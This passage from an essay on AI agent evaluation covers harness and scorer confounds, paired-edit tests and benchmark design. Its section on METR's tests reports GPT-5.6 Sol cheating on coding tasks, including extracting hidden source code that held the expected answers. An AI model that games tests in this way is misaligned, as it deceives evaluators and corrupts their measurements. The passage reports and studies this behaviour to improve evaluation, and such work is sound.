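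Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a correct response to edits requires three right answers and accuracy requires only one. A model that got each answer right independently with probability 0.62 would get all three right 24% of the time, which is less than the 32% observed. The gap shows that accuracy on the original tasks can't stand in for correct response to edits, but it isn't by itself evidence that the models ignore relevant edits. The difference between 91.8% and 16.8% in the first experiment is better evidence of that, at least for edits that make the answer unknown.

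### Behaviours missing from the list

A battery that passes the audit can still fail to identify the quantity if the agent has a behaviour that nobody listed. In the debugging example, an agent might have memorised the published solution and report whichever line differs from it, ignoring variable names. It would answer "line 5", "no fault" and "line 5", the same as the agent that updates correctly. But it would fail on programs it has never seen, so the claim is false of it and the battery has a collision.

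With this behaviour on the list, the evaluator can see that the battery needs a program written after the model's training ended. But no list can be complete, because for any finite battery one can describe an agent that has stored the right answers to exactly those tasks and fails on all others. The evaluator has to judge which behaviours are plausible, and can ask people who did not design the battery to suggest shortcuts. If the agent's results then match none of the listed patterns, the evaluator should extend the list and repeat the audit.

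Another option is to replace the list with a mathematical family that contains infinitely many behaviours. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, do this for models that estimate the speed of a falling droplet from a video with a ruler in the frame. The correct speed is the product of the distance in pixels (m), the millimetres per pixel shown by the ruler (c) and the frame rate (f). They assume that the model's answer has the form

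answer = k · m^θ₁ · c^θ₂ · f^θ₃

where k is a constant and each exponent measures how strongly the answer depends on one input. All three exponents are 1 for a model that measures correctly, and an exponent of 0 means that the model ignores that input.

Relabelling the ruler so that c doubles should multiply the answer by 2^θ₂. If the answer doesn't change, θ₂ is 0, but the model might be ignoring only the ruler or might give the same speed for every video. A larger change to the ruler can't separate these explanations, because its effect also depends only on θ₂. Enlarging the whole frame can separate them, because it increases m and reduces c by the same factor. The answer then changes if the model ignores only the ruler and stays the same if the model always gives one speed. In general, Khanbayov and colleagues prove that identifying the dependence on n inputs takes at least n edits, none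 of which can be equivalent to a combination of the others.

The assumed family can be wrong too. For the model Qwen2.5-VL, halving c implied θ₂ = 0.33 and doubling it implied θ₂ = −0.31, so no single exponent fits. The researchers could detect this only because they tried two sizes of the same edit. The second size adds nothing if the assumed family is right, but it tests that assumption.

They also work out, before any run, the best score a model can get without reading the ruler. Their test shows three different scales equally often, and no single answer counts as right for more than one of them, so the limit is one third. When they asked three models what scale the ruler showed, the models were right in 0 of 243, 1 of 240 and 0 of 243 cases. When they told the same models to ignore the video and report a fixed value, all three scored exactly one third. The higher score therefore doesn't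 show that the models read the ruler better.

### Edits that differ in form

The relevant and irrelevant edits in Luo and colleagues' puzzles differed in type and surface form as well as in their effect on the answer. A model could therefore have responded to an edit's appearance rather than its meaning, and the list omits this behaviour too.

The evaluator can sometimes match the two edits closely. In the share-price program, the faulty expression was `v + mi`. Changing it to `v - mi` repairs the fault. Changing it to `mi + v` is about as small an edit but leaves the fault in place.

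If an exact match isn't possible, the evaluator can compare the edit with paraphrases of similar size. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1% of its answers, so the first figure alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender. In their method, a language model writes a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text as the edit under study, and the evaluator tests whether the edit has a larger effect than the paraphrase. When they applied this to an earlier study of how patient demographics and writing style affect medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. The method can still detect real effects, since they used it to find clear gender bias when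 models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that the edit has no effect of its own, especially if the evaluator only counts changed answers. Yang and colleagues found that comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each answer is much more sensitive than counting changed answers, because it detects shifts, such as from 95% to 85%, that leave the answer the same.

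Automatically generated paraphrases can also change the meaning. *FormInv* reports that 47% of such paraphrases of one type in its own mathematical data were wrong. In another benchmark, MathCheck, only 4 of 129 groups contained a faulty paraphrase, but removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

### Agents that mix behaviours

Luo and colleagues also considered an agent that sometimes updates correctly and sometimes doesn't update at all, and found that they could recover such mixtures only coarsely from their observations. What an evaluator can learn depends on whether the behaviour varies between tasks or between runs of the same task.

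If what is being measured varies between tasks, the evaluator should keep each task's results together. In the 232 cases where the two models got the original puzzle right, they were right after the relevant edit in 39 and after the irrelevant edit in 213. From these totals alone, they could have got both edited versions right in anywhere from 20 to 39 cases, and the paired results show that they did so in 32. Basse and Bojinov give the general version of this problem, in which the separate distributions of two variables don't determine their joint distribution.

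Pairing doesn't help if the behaviour varies between runs, because each run contains only one version of the task. Suppose an agent is right in 90% of runs with the relevant edit and 80% of runs with the irrelevant edit. If it mixes only the three behaviours in the debugging example, it would ignore either edit in 10% of runs, react to either in 20%, and update correctly in the remaining 70%. If it can also behave in a way that gets both versions wrong, the share of runs in which it updates correctly could be anywhere from 70% to 80%, and more runs would not narrow that range to a single value.

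Detecting occasional failures also takes many runs, even when the audit finds no collision. An agent that updates correctly in 90% of runs has a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row, and the chance of seeing no failure falls below 5% only after 29 runs. For an agent that fails once in a thousand runs, that takes almost 3,000. Both agents are distinguishable in principle from one that never fails. *What can be estimated?* (2019) makes the general point that identifiability does not guarantee a stable estimate, because a small error in the data can produce a large error in the answer. The evaluator should therefore decide before the first run what failure rate would matter for the claim, and plan enough runs to detect it.

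## Separating the agent from its harness and its scorer

An audit of the planned observations assumes that each recorded answer comes from the agent under test. But the harness may have made some of the decisions behind the answer, and the scorer may reward something other than a correct result. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, therefore write a benchmark score as

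S(m, c, j)

where m is the model, c is the harness and j is the scorer. A leaderboard usually uses one harness, c₀, and one scorer, j₀, and lists S(m, c₀, j₀) for each model. Readers treat the list as a ranking of the models, but it may not be one. If the harness does all the work, every model gets the same score and the list contains no information about m. If the scores differ, their order may hold only for c₀ and j₀.

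*MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the work of a harness into three procedures. The first builds the model's input text at each step, the second carries out the model's action and updates the run's state, and the third determines when to stop. Any of them can do work that a reader would credit to the model.

### A leaderboard that a script can match

Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent has to collect trade records from a simulated data service, one page at a time. The service returns temporary errors, duplicate rows and rows of totals. The agent should retry failed requests, remove the duplicates and totals, and submit the remaining records with a description of the data and a log of the run. A seed number determines all the data, so the researchers can regenerate the correct answer for any run.

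On the published leaderboard, the frontier models Kimi and Claude both average 97.5 out of 100. A script that uses no language model gets 96.8, because the original harness retries failed requests, fetches every page, removes duplicates, computes totals, and submits the result, while the model only fills in slots in a template. On one task, two unrelated open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, got exactly the same score on every seed.

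The scorer also never compared the submitted records with the correct ones. It checked only the format of the submission and the agent's own description of it. Under "correctness", for example, it compared the number of rows submitted with the number the agent reported. When the researchers gave it prepared submissions, correct records scored 0.987 out of 1, and so did invented records with a consistent description. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648. Correct records lost 0.398 when the description contradicted them.

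### When a score depends on the model

Zhang and colleagues generalise from this case in two propositions. The first covers scores that can't identify anything about the model. If the harness makes every decision the task is meant to test, and the scorer checks only format and self-description, then any two models that fill in the template equivalently get the same score. No calculation on the leaderboard can then recover a property of either model.

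The two models get the same score because they produce the same submission. This proof uses only the condition on the harness, since even an accurate scorer would give identical submissions identical scores. The condition on the scorer matters once the evaluator tries to repair the harness, because the submissions then differ but a bad scorer can still grade them wrongly.

The second proposition is the converse. If the model makes every decision under test, and the score always rises with the true quality of the work, then the score depends only on the model's decisions in the seeded environment. Any difference between two models' scores on the same seed then reflects a difference in behaviour, but not necessarily in capability. A model that samples its answers at random can behave differently in two runs of the same seed, and it can also fail at a part of the task unrelated to the claim.

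From these propositions they derive a rule that an evaluator can check before any run:

D_claimed ⊆ D_model

The model must make every decision that the evaluator claims to measure. For instance, if the harness retries every failed request, the evaluator cannot claim to measure how well the model recovers from errors. In a test of fault-finding, a harness that runs the program and shows the model only the function that crashed has done part of the search. The evaluator can either let the model make these decisions or describe the score as the performance of the whole system.

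The rule is necessary but not sufficient, because the decision must also vary and affect the score. A second harness did the mechanical work and left the model one choice after an error, to retry or to skip. In 120 runs, the models never chose to skip. Because the choice never varied, more runs of the same kind could not show how well the models make it. An easy check beforehand is to run one script that always retries and another that always skips. If both get the same score, the choice doesn't affect the result.

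### Repairing ComtradeBench

A third harness left every decision to the model and had it write out and submit the cleaned records. The researchers ran seven models with the original harness and with this one, on a task with duplicate rows, using five seeds. They scored every run twice, once with the original scorer and once against the true records. The second score is F1, which is 1 if the agent submits exactly the right records and 0 if it submits none of them.

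With the original harness, all seven models submitted identical files, so each of them got 0.987 from the original scorer and 1.000 on F1. Replacing the scorer alone therefore left them tied. With the new harness, their scores differed:

| Model | F1 | Original scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
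| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

Replacing only the harness produced scores that separated the models but were inaccurate. Four models with perfect records scored from 0.768 to 0.948, and Llama scored 0.523 even though its records were all wrong. The scores reflected the correctness of each model's work only after both repairs.

The researchers then ran eight models on five tasks with ten seeds each. Average F1 ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama and Qwen. With the harness that did the mechanical work, Llama collected about 83% of the records, but when it had to write them out itself, it submitted an empty file. Qwen never produced a valid submission. The new harness therefore also tests whether a model can copy out a long list, which few people would count as part of recovering from errors, so the zeros don't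 show that those two models handle errors badly. The researchers dropped a sixth task because its 750 rows were too long for any model to submit at once.

The faulty scorer also affected one of their own experiments. They had preregistered the hypothesis that agents do worse when faults increase as the agent makes progress than when faults stay constant at the same average level. The first test found no effect, but it used the harness under which no model ever chose to skip. They repeated it with the new harness and the original scorer, as registered. Llama and Claude again showed no effect, but GPT-5 showed a difference of 0.011 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.023, p = 0.034). This confirmed the hypothesis because the registration required an effect in only one frontier reasoning model. When the researchers rescored the same runs against the true records, the difference fell to about zero. The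 original result was already weak evidence, since three independent tests at the 5% level have about a 14% chance of at least one false positive.

A follow-up that limited the number of requests found that escalating faults lowered scores for all three models. But a script that always retries lost 0.096, more than any of the models. The limit itself accounts for the loss, because retries use up requests, and the models' decisions only reduced it. Without the script for comparison, the loss could have looked like a weakness of the models.

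### Harness effects on other benchmarks

ComtradeBench is one small, artificial benchmark, so the researchers also checked τ-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer-service conversations. Its scorer compares the final state of a database with the correct state. The scorer gave 1 to a recorded successful run and 0 to copies of that run with a wrong database entry or a wrong answer, so it doesn't have ComtradeBench's fault. They also checked BFCL, a benchmark of function calls. Its scorer accepted the correct call for all 400 tasks and rejected four kinds of faulty call every time, although it only checks calls against a specification and doesn't run them.

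Zhang and colleagues ran three models with each of the four harnesses in τ-bench. Changing only the harness moved one model's score by as much as 0.267 and changed the ranking. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one harness and came last under another. These estimates are rough because each score comes from one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. They found no statistically significant differences and say that chance variation was about as large as the effects.

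In the τ-bench results, the harness accounts for an estimated 2.9% of the variance and the model for 0.8%. With 180 results, four harnesses and three models, chance alone would give average shares of up to 1.7% for the harness and 1.1% for the model. These figures are therefore a good reason to run a larger test, but weak evidence that the harness matters more than the model.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

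Much larger harness effects have since appeared in tests of frontier models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

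The headline scores also use different settings for how much the model reasons. The table below compares the harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum reasoning effort, scores under the two harnesses differ by 35.9 points. Effort makes a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the other, where scores are so close to 100% that they leave little room for differences.

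News reports then compared scores from different harnesses. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, many compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The 7.8% comes from the Standard harness, under which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage.

OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth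 as many output tokens. OpenAI uses both settings in its products and trains its models to work with them.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the mechanism is plausible and ARC Prize's figures for Astra are consistent with it. The experiment shows that the Standard harness lowers the score of an OpenAI model, but not that it treats other developers' models better. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. If the claimed score holds up on the same games, the Standard harness puts more than one developer's models at a disadvantage. But Strands Agents reported that score itself, and its harness may help the model in other ways.

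ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare when each has to decide what to write down, which ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built. By Zhang and colleagues' rule, the Standard harness suits a claim that includes managing one's own notes. If the claim is only about learning the rules of unfamiliar games, the Standard harness's scores also reflect an unrelated handicap. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now covers both harnesses.

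### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

The scorer can make as much difference as the harness. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs a model on software tasks and records how long people take to do each one. It then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a battery of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

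When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on what the scorer does with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
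|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that provide most of the information.

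Discarding the runs in which a model cheats assumes that, without cheating, it would have succeeded as often in those runs as in the others. This is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. Without cheating, it might have passed anywhere from none to all five of those runs, so its honest success rate is somewhere between 20% and 70%. To narrow the range, the evaluator has to close the loopholes and run the task again.

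METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so a new harness can also change how much the scoring rule matters. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Such tasks have no hidden test suite for a model to extract, but their scores depend on the graders' judgement.

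### One harness for every model

The most direct remedy is to run every model with the same harness. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that a difference in scores can be attributed to the models only if everything else is constant. One harness they examined has a prompt of about 200 words that only sets the output format, while another has a prompt of about 2,000 words that includes worked examples and a procedure for revising plans. Some harnesses reject a tool call because of a misplaced comma, while others repair it and continue.

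Their proposal applies only to comparisons between models. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools, and companies could use any harness in their products. They point to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which has already run several models on several benchmarks with one shared harness. They also compare the standard harness to a wind tunnel, which fixes the air's density, temperature and speed so that only the wing varies.

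A common harness gives the difference S(m₁, c₀, j₀) − S(m₂, c₀, j₀), which may not hold for other harnesses. Similarly, an engineer who tests two wings at one air speed learns which is better at that speed, but the order could reverse at another. A common harness may also fail to distinguish the models at all, as in ComtradeBench, where every model ran in the same harness and they all tied.

Some evidence suggests that harnesses suit some models better than others. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which models fine-tuned on traces from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while base models changed far less. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that proprietary models perform best with their own developers' software. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 model-harness combinations on three benchmarks, and both the ranking of the models and the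 best harness for each model changed with the benchmark. That study ran each task once and didn't fully match settings and budgets, so chance and those mismatches may explain part of the result.

Estimates of the average effect of a harness vary widely. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that on Claw-SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites results from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, where scores spanned only 4.9 points across five harnesses and 16.8 points across twelve models. The range across models was therefore 3.4 times as wide, but part of that difference arises because larger samples tend to span wider ranges. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation across models was about 2.5 times that across harnesses. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models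 with a new task suite and new evaluation software, most estimates stayed within the earlier confidence intervals.

To judge whether a common harness is fair, the evaluator needs to know how much its effect varies between models, which these averages don't show. A harness that lowers every model's score by 20 points leaves the differences between them unchanged, but one that lowers only half the models' scores by 5 points can change the ranking. A test with one harness can't measure this variation.

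### Crossing models with harnesses

A crossed design runs every model with every harness. Suppose an evaluator tests models A, B and C with harnesses X, Y and Z, and runs the whole battery twice for each pair. The table gives the average of each pair's two scores. In every pair, one score was one point above that average and the other was one point below.

| Model | X | Y | Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
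| A | 80 | 62 | 62 | 68 |
| B | 60 | 66 | 54 | 60 |
| C | 58 | 52 | 46 | 52 |
| Average | 66 | 60 | 54 | 60 |

Model A is best on average, but B beats it under harness Y. The evaluator can divide the variance into four components:

1. Repeated runs. Two scores one point either side of their average have a variance of 2.
2. Interaction between model and harness. Model A is 8 points above the overall average of 60 and harness X is 6 above it, so without any interaction A would score 74 with X. It scores 80, which leaves 6. Four cells have a remainder of 6 or −6 and the others have none. The sum of squares is 144, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives 36. Averages of two runs contribute 2/2 = 1 to this by chance, so the interaction component is 35.
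3. Models. The averages 68, 60 and 52 have a variance of 64. Interaction and chance account for 36/3 = 12 of it, which leaves 52.
4. Harnesses. The averages 66, 60 and 54 have a variance of 36, and subtracting the same 12 leaves 24.

When all models share one harness, the harness component moves every score equally, so it doesn't affect comparisons between models, but the interaction still does. With one run and one harness, real differences between models make up 52/(52 + 35 + 2), or 58%, of the variance in their scores. Unlimited runs with that harness would raise the figure only to 60%. One run with each of three harnesses would raise it to 81%, because averaging reduces both the interaction variance and the chance variance to a third. An evaluator with three runs per model should therefore spread them over three harnesses.

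With only three models and three harnesses, real estimates of these components would be very uncertain. They would also apply only to harnesses like the ones in the table. If X, Y and Z are minor variants of one design, the interaction will look smaller than it is across the harnesses people use.

The main expense is the number of runs. ARC Prize spent about $359,000 on the scores it published for Astra alone, at six levels of reasoning effort under two harnesses. An evaluator who saves money by running each pair only once can't distinguish the interaction from chance using whole scores. *MedicalHarness* separates the same four components while holding the tasks, model version, context window, time limit and seeds constant. It runs each harness as released, including its prompts and stopping rules. Harness-Bench also crosses complete harnesses with models. These designs show that a harness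 matters, but not which part of it is responsible. Finding that out requires changing one part at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did when they moved decisions from the harness to the model.

### The best harness, or a different label

OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings that best match how they are used in products, which in practice means a different harness for each model. This approach suits claims about what each model can achieve with good support, including claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. But it also makes the result depend on how much effort each developer put into its harness. As with prompt wording, the evaluator should select the harness on one set of tasks and measure the score on another, and should give every model a similar tuning budget.

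A powerful harness can also change what the model does. ARC Prize tested Astra with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements. The people who provided the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

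The simplest remedy is to report every score as a result for a particular combination of model and harness. According to *Doc2Harness*, Harness-Bench recommends this on the basis of 106 tasks. Zhang and colleagues instead use an audit to decide how to label each score. A score supports a claim about the model only if the scorer distinguishes good work from bad, the model makes the decisions in question, and others can replay the run. τ-bench's scorer meets the first condition, but nobody has controlled for its harness, so its scores describe the model and harness together. ComtradeBench's original scores show only that the agent's report had the required form.

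Relabelling needs no new runs and has no downside for someone buying that exact system. But it doesn't help a developer who is choosing a model for a different harness, or a regulator who wants to know what a model could do with a better harness.

### Reporting scores from many runs

Whichever remedy the evaluator chooses, readers need to know which m, c and j produced the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes publishing a "Harness Card" with each result and keeping separate leaderboard tracks for fixed-harness and crossed designs. It concedes that disclosure alone may not stop developers from picking the harness that makes their model look best.

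The report should also account for every run the evaluator started. An agent that passes 60 of 100 runs, fails 20 and crashes in 20 has a success rate of 60% if crashes count as failures, or 75% if they are excluded. METR publishes the result under each rule, so readers can see how much the choice changes the rate.

For a fixed number of runs, adding tasks gives a more precise estimate of an agent's average pass rate than repeating the same tasks. Suppose an agent passes 70% of runs on average and its pass rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Ten runs on each of five tasks give a standard error of about 14 points for its average on similar tasks, while one run on each of 50 tasks gives about 6.5 points. The evaluator still needs repeated runs to show whether a difference between harnesses is more than chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports each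 harness difference next to the variation between reruns, along with the smallest difference detectable with its tasks.

An average can also hide how often an agent fails badly. In the repaired ComtradeBench, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same mean, 0.930 and 0.924. In the worst fifth of their runs, GPT-5 averaged 0.720 and Haiku 0.799, and GPT-5's worst run scored 0 while Haiku's scored 0.787. But GPT-5 scored at least 0.9 in 72% of runs, compared with 60% for Haiku. Haiku is the better choice if a single very bad run would do serious harm, and GPT-5 is better if someone checks the output and can discard the failures.

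The worst run is a useful warning but a poor estimate, because more runs make a rare failure more likely to appear.

Even a full set of such figures doesn't explain why an agent failed. On the task with duplicate rows, GPT-4o tended to get either everything right or nothing, which could look like bad luck with the seeds. Zhang and colleagues ran the model on the task 30 more times and read the traces. GPT-4o often began by asking for page 0, which doesn't exist. It went on to try a different page number in all 14 successful runs and in none of the 16 failures.

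## Running paired versions of tasks and comparing the traces

A trace can suggest why an agent failed, as GPT-4o's requests for page 0 did, but it can't show whether a correct answer depended on the task's data. To find that out, the evaluator has to change the data and run the agent again. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) sets out a procedure for this and applies it to agents that analyse biological data.

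### Preserving, withdrawing and reversing the evidence

One of their tasks asks which of four genes marks endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The agent gets a file that records how active each gene is in each of many single cells. The correct answer is PECAM1. It is a well-known marker, so a model may give the right answer without using the file. The procedure has four steps:

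1. Before any run, choose a reference statistic, which is a calculation that gives the answer the data support. Here it is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and the gene with the largest difference is the answer.
2. Make three edited versions of the file. One preserves the evidence and only shuffles the cells and genes and renames the samples. Another withdraws the evidence by deleting PECAM1. The last reverses it by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell.
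3. Recompute the statistic on each version. It should still give PECAM1 when the edit preserves the evidence, give PAX7 when the edit reverses it, and be impossible to compute for PECAM1 when the gene is missing.
4. Run the same agent with the same prompt on every version, each time in a fresh environment.

The edited files must not contain clues that they were edited. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file. The data files also contained precomputed summaries that would still have shown the original evidence. Zhang and Li therefore removed the summaries and used one program to write every version, including the original, so that an agent could not tell them apart by their formatting.

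Choosing the statistic also tests the questions. A single statistic could settle only 22 of the 193 questions in the BAISBench benchmark. The original data did not support the official answer to four of these, in one case because the relevant gene was missing from the files. That left 18 questions from 13 studies.

### Scoring the paired runs

Let E be the original data, E₀ the version that preserves the evidence, E₁ the version that withdraws it and E₂ the version that reverses it. The agent's answer is a(E), the correct answer is c, and the answer that the reversed data support is c′. A flag is an explicit statement by the agent that the data do not support an answer. The measures are:

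- Invariance = P(a(E₀) = a(E))
- Responsiveness to withdrawal = P(a(E₁) ≠ a(E), or the agent flags E₁)
- Responsiveness to reversal = P(a(E₂) = c′)
- Evidence-grounded accuracy = P(a(E) = c, and the agent responds to withdrawal, and a(E₂) = c′)

Evidence-grounded accuracy counts a correct answer only if the agent also responds to both relevant edits. A strict version requires the agent to flag that evidence is missing after it is withdrawn, because switching to another unsupported answer is not an appropriate response.

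This invented example has ten runs on the original data, each matched with a repeat and with one run on each edited version. The correct answer for the original data is A, and the reversed data support B.

| Run | Original | Repeat | Preserved | Withdrawn | Reversed | Evidence-grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A, flagged | B | Yes |
| 2 | A | A | A | A, flagged | B | Yes |
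| 3 | A | A | A | A, flagged | B | Yes |
| 4 | A | A | A | C | B | Yes |
| 5 | A | A | A | A | B | No |
| 6 | A | A | A | A | B | No |
| 7 | A | A | A | A, flagged | A | No |
| 8 | A | A | A | A | A | No |
| 9 | A | A | A | A | A | No |
| 10 | C | A | A | C | B | No |

Ordinary accuracy is 9/10. Invariance is also 9/10, because only run 10 has a different answer on the preserved version. The agent responds to withdrawal in 5/10 runs (1 to 4 and 7) and to reversal in 7/10 (1 to 6 and 10). Evidence-grounded accuracy is 4/10, and its strict version is 3/10 because run 4 has no flag.

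The nine correct runs follow different patterns. In runs 5 and 6, the agent keeps its answer when the evidence is removed but changes it when the evidence supports a different one. This can happen if the agent rules out the other options. In runs 8 and 9, it gives the same answer throughout, which can happen if it answers from memory. These behavioural patterns don't establish what happened inside the model. Because each version is a separate run, they are also better evidence of how the agent tends to act on the task than of why it gave any one answer.

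### What one run can't show

Zhang and Li prove that a scorer can't tell from one run on the original data whether the answer depended on the evidence, even if it reads the whole trace. For example, one agent might change its answer when the evidence is reversed. A second agent could reproduce the trace of one of the first agent's runs on the original data, as long as everything it reads matches the original file. If it reads anything different, it finishes the analysis but still returns the original answer.

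On the original data, both agents take the same steps, see the same outputs and give the same answer, but only one agent's answer depends on the evidence. The two agents form a collision, in the sense used in the pre-run audit, and recording more detail from the same run won't remove it.

The proof assumes that the agent read something the edit would change. If a complete trace shows that the agent never opened the file, its answer can't have depended on the contents. A trace can therefore sometimes rule out dependence on the evidence, but can't establish it.

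Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowing When to Intervene* that recorded runs can suggest where reviewing an agent's tool calls would help. To measure the effect of a review, however, they assign reviews at random during new runs.

### How much accuracy depended on the data

Zhang and Li ran each model in the table three times on every version of the 18 questions. The figures are percentages.

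| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit after withdrawal | Follows reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 35 |

On average, the three Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without any data, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. When an edit preserved the evidence, they gave the same answer 98% of the time, which is also how often two runs on the original data agreed. The changes in their answers after the other edits are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

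After the researchers withdrew the evidence, the benchmark's scorer still gave the Claude models 77% of full credit. In one such run, Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was missing from the file and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The models flagged the missing evidence in 35% of the runs without it, and they still gave the official answer in 84% of the runs they flagged.

The 41% probably understates how much the models used the data. An agent that rules out the other three genes by checking them has used the data to reach its answer, but the measure counts it only if it flags the gap. About a fifth of the correct runs showed this pattern. Counting them would raise the figure to about 60%, although the models may also have ruled out some options from memory.

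Following reversed evidence isn't always right either, since a biologist who found a textbook marker in the wrong cells might reasonably suspect a labelling error. Zhang and Li reply that in most runs that kept the original answer, the output never mentioned a conflict. Edits that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, raised how often the models followed the evidence only from 61% to 67%. But the output claimed full support from the data in only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer, so it often expressed some doubt.

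To test whether the models could analyse the data, the researchers replaced gene names with meaningless identifiers in ten tasks. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while their accuracy with data barely changed, from 94% to 91%. The models followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. This is strong evidence that they could do the analysis and that the gene names were interfering with it. It doesn't show whether the models had stubbornly relied on recall or reasonably suspected an error, because a model that doesn't know which gene it is looking at has no reason to suspect one.

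Prior knowledge has a similar effect on answers about images. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that when an edited picture contradicts what is normal, models' errors often match the usual answer, especially in counting questions. Agents can respond well to some relevant edits and badly to others. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), an agent stopped naming a founder's birthplace once the researchers deleted the passage that gave it, but it still had trouble with changes to the scope of a statement.

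With only 18 questions, the ranking of the models is uncertain. Haiku has the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, but part of its lead comes from changing its answer after withdrawal without flagging the gap. Under the strict version, all the agents score between 17% and 28%.

### Scorers that penalise the right response

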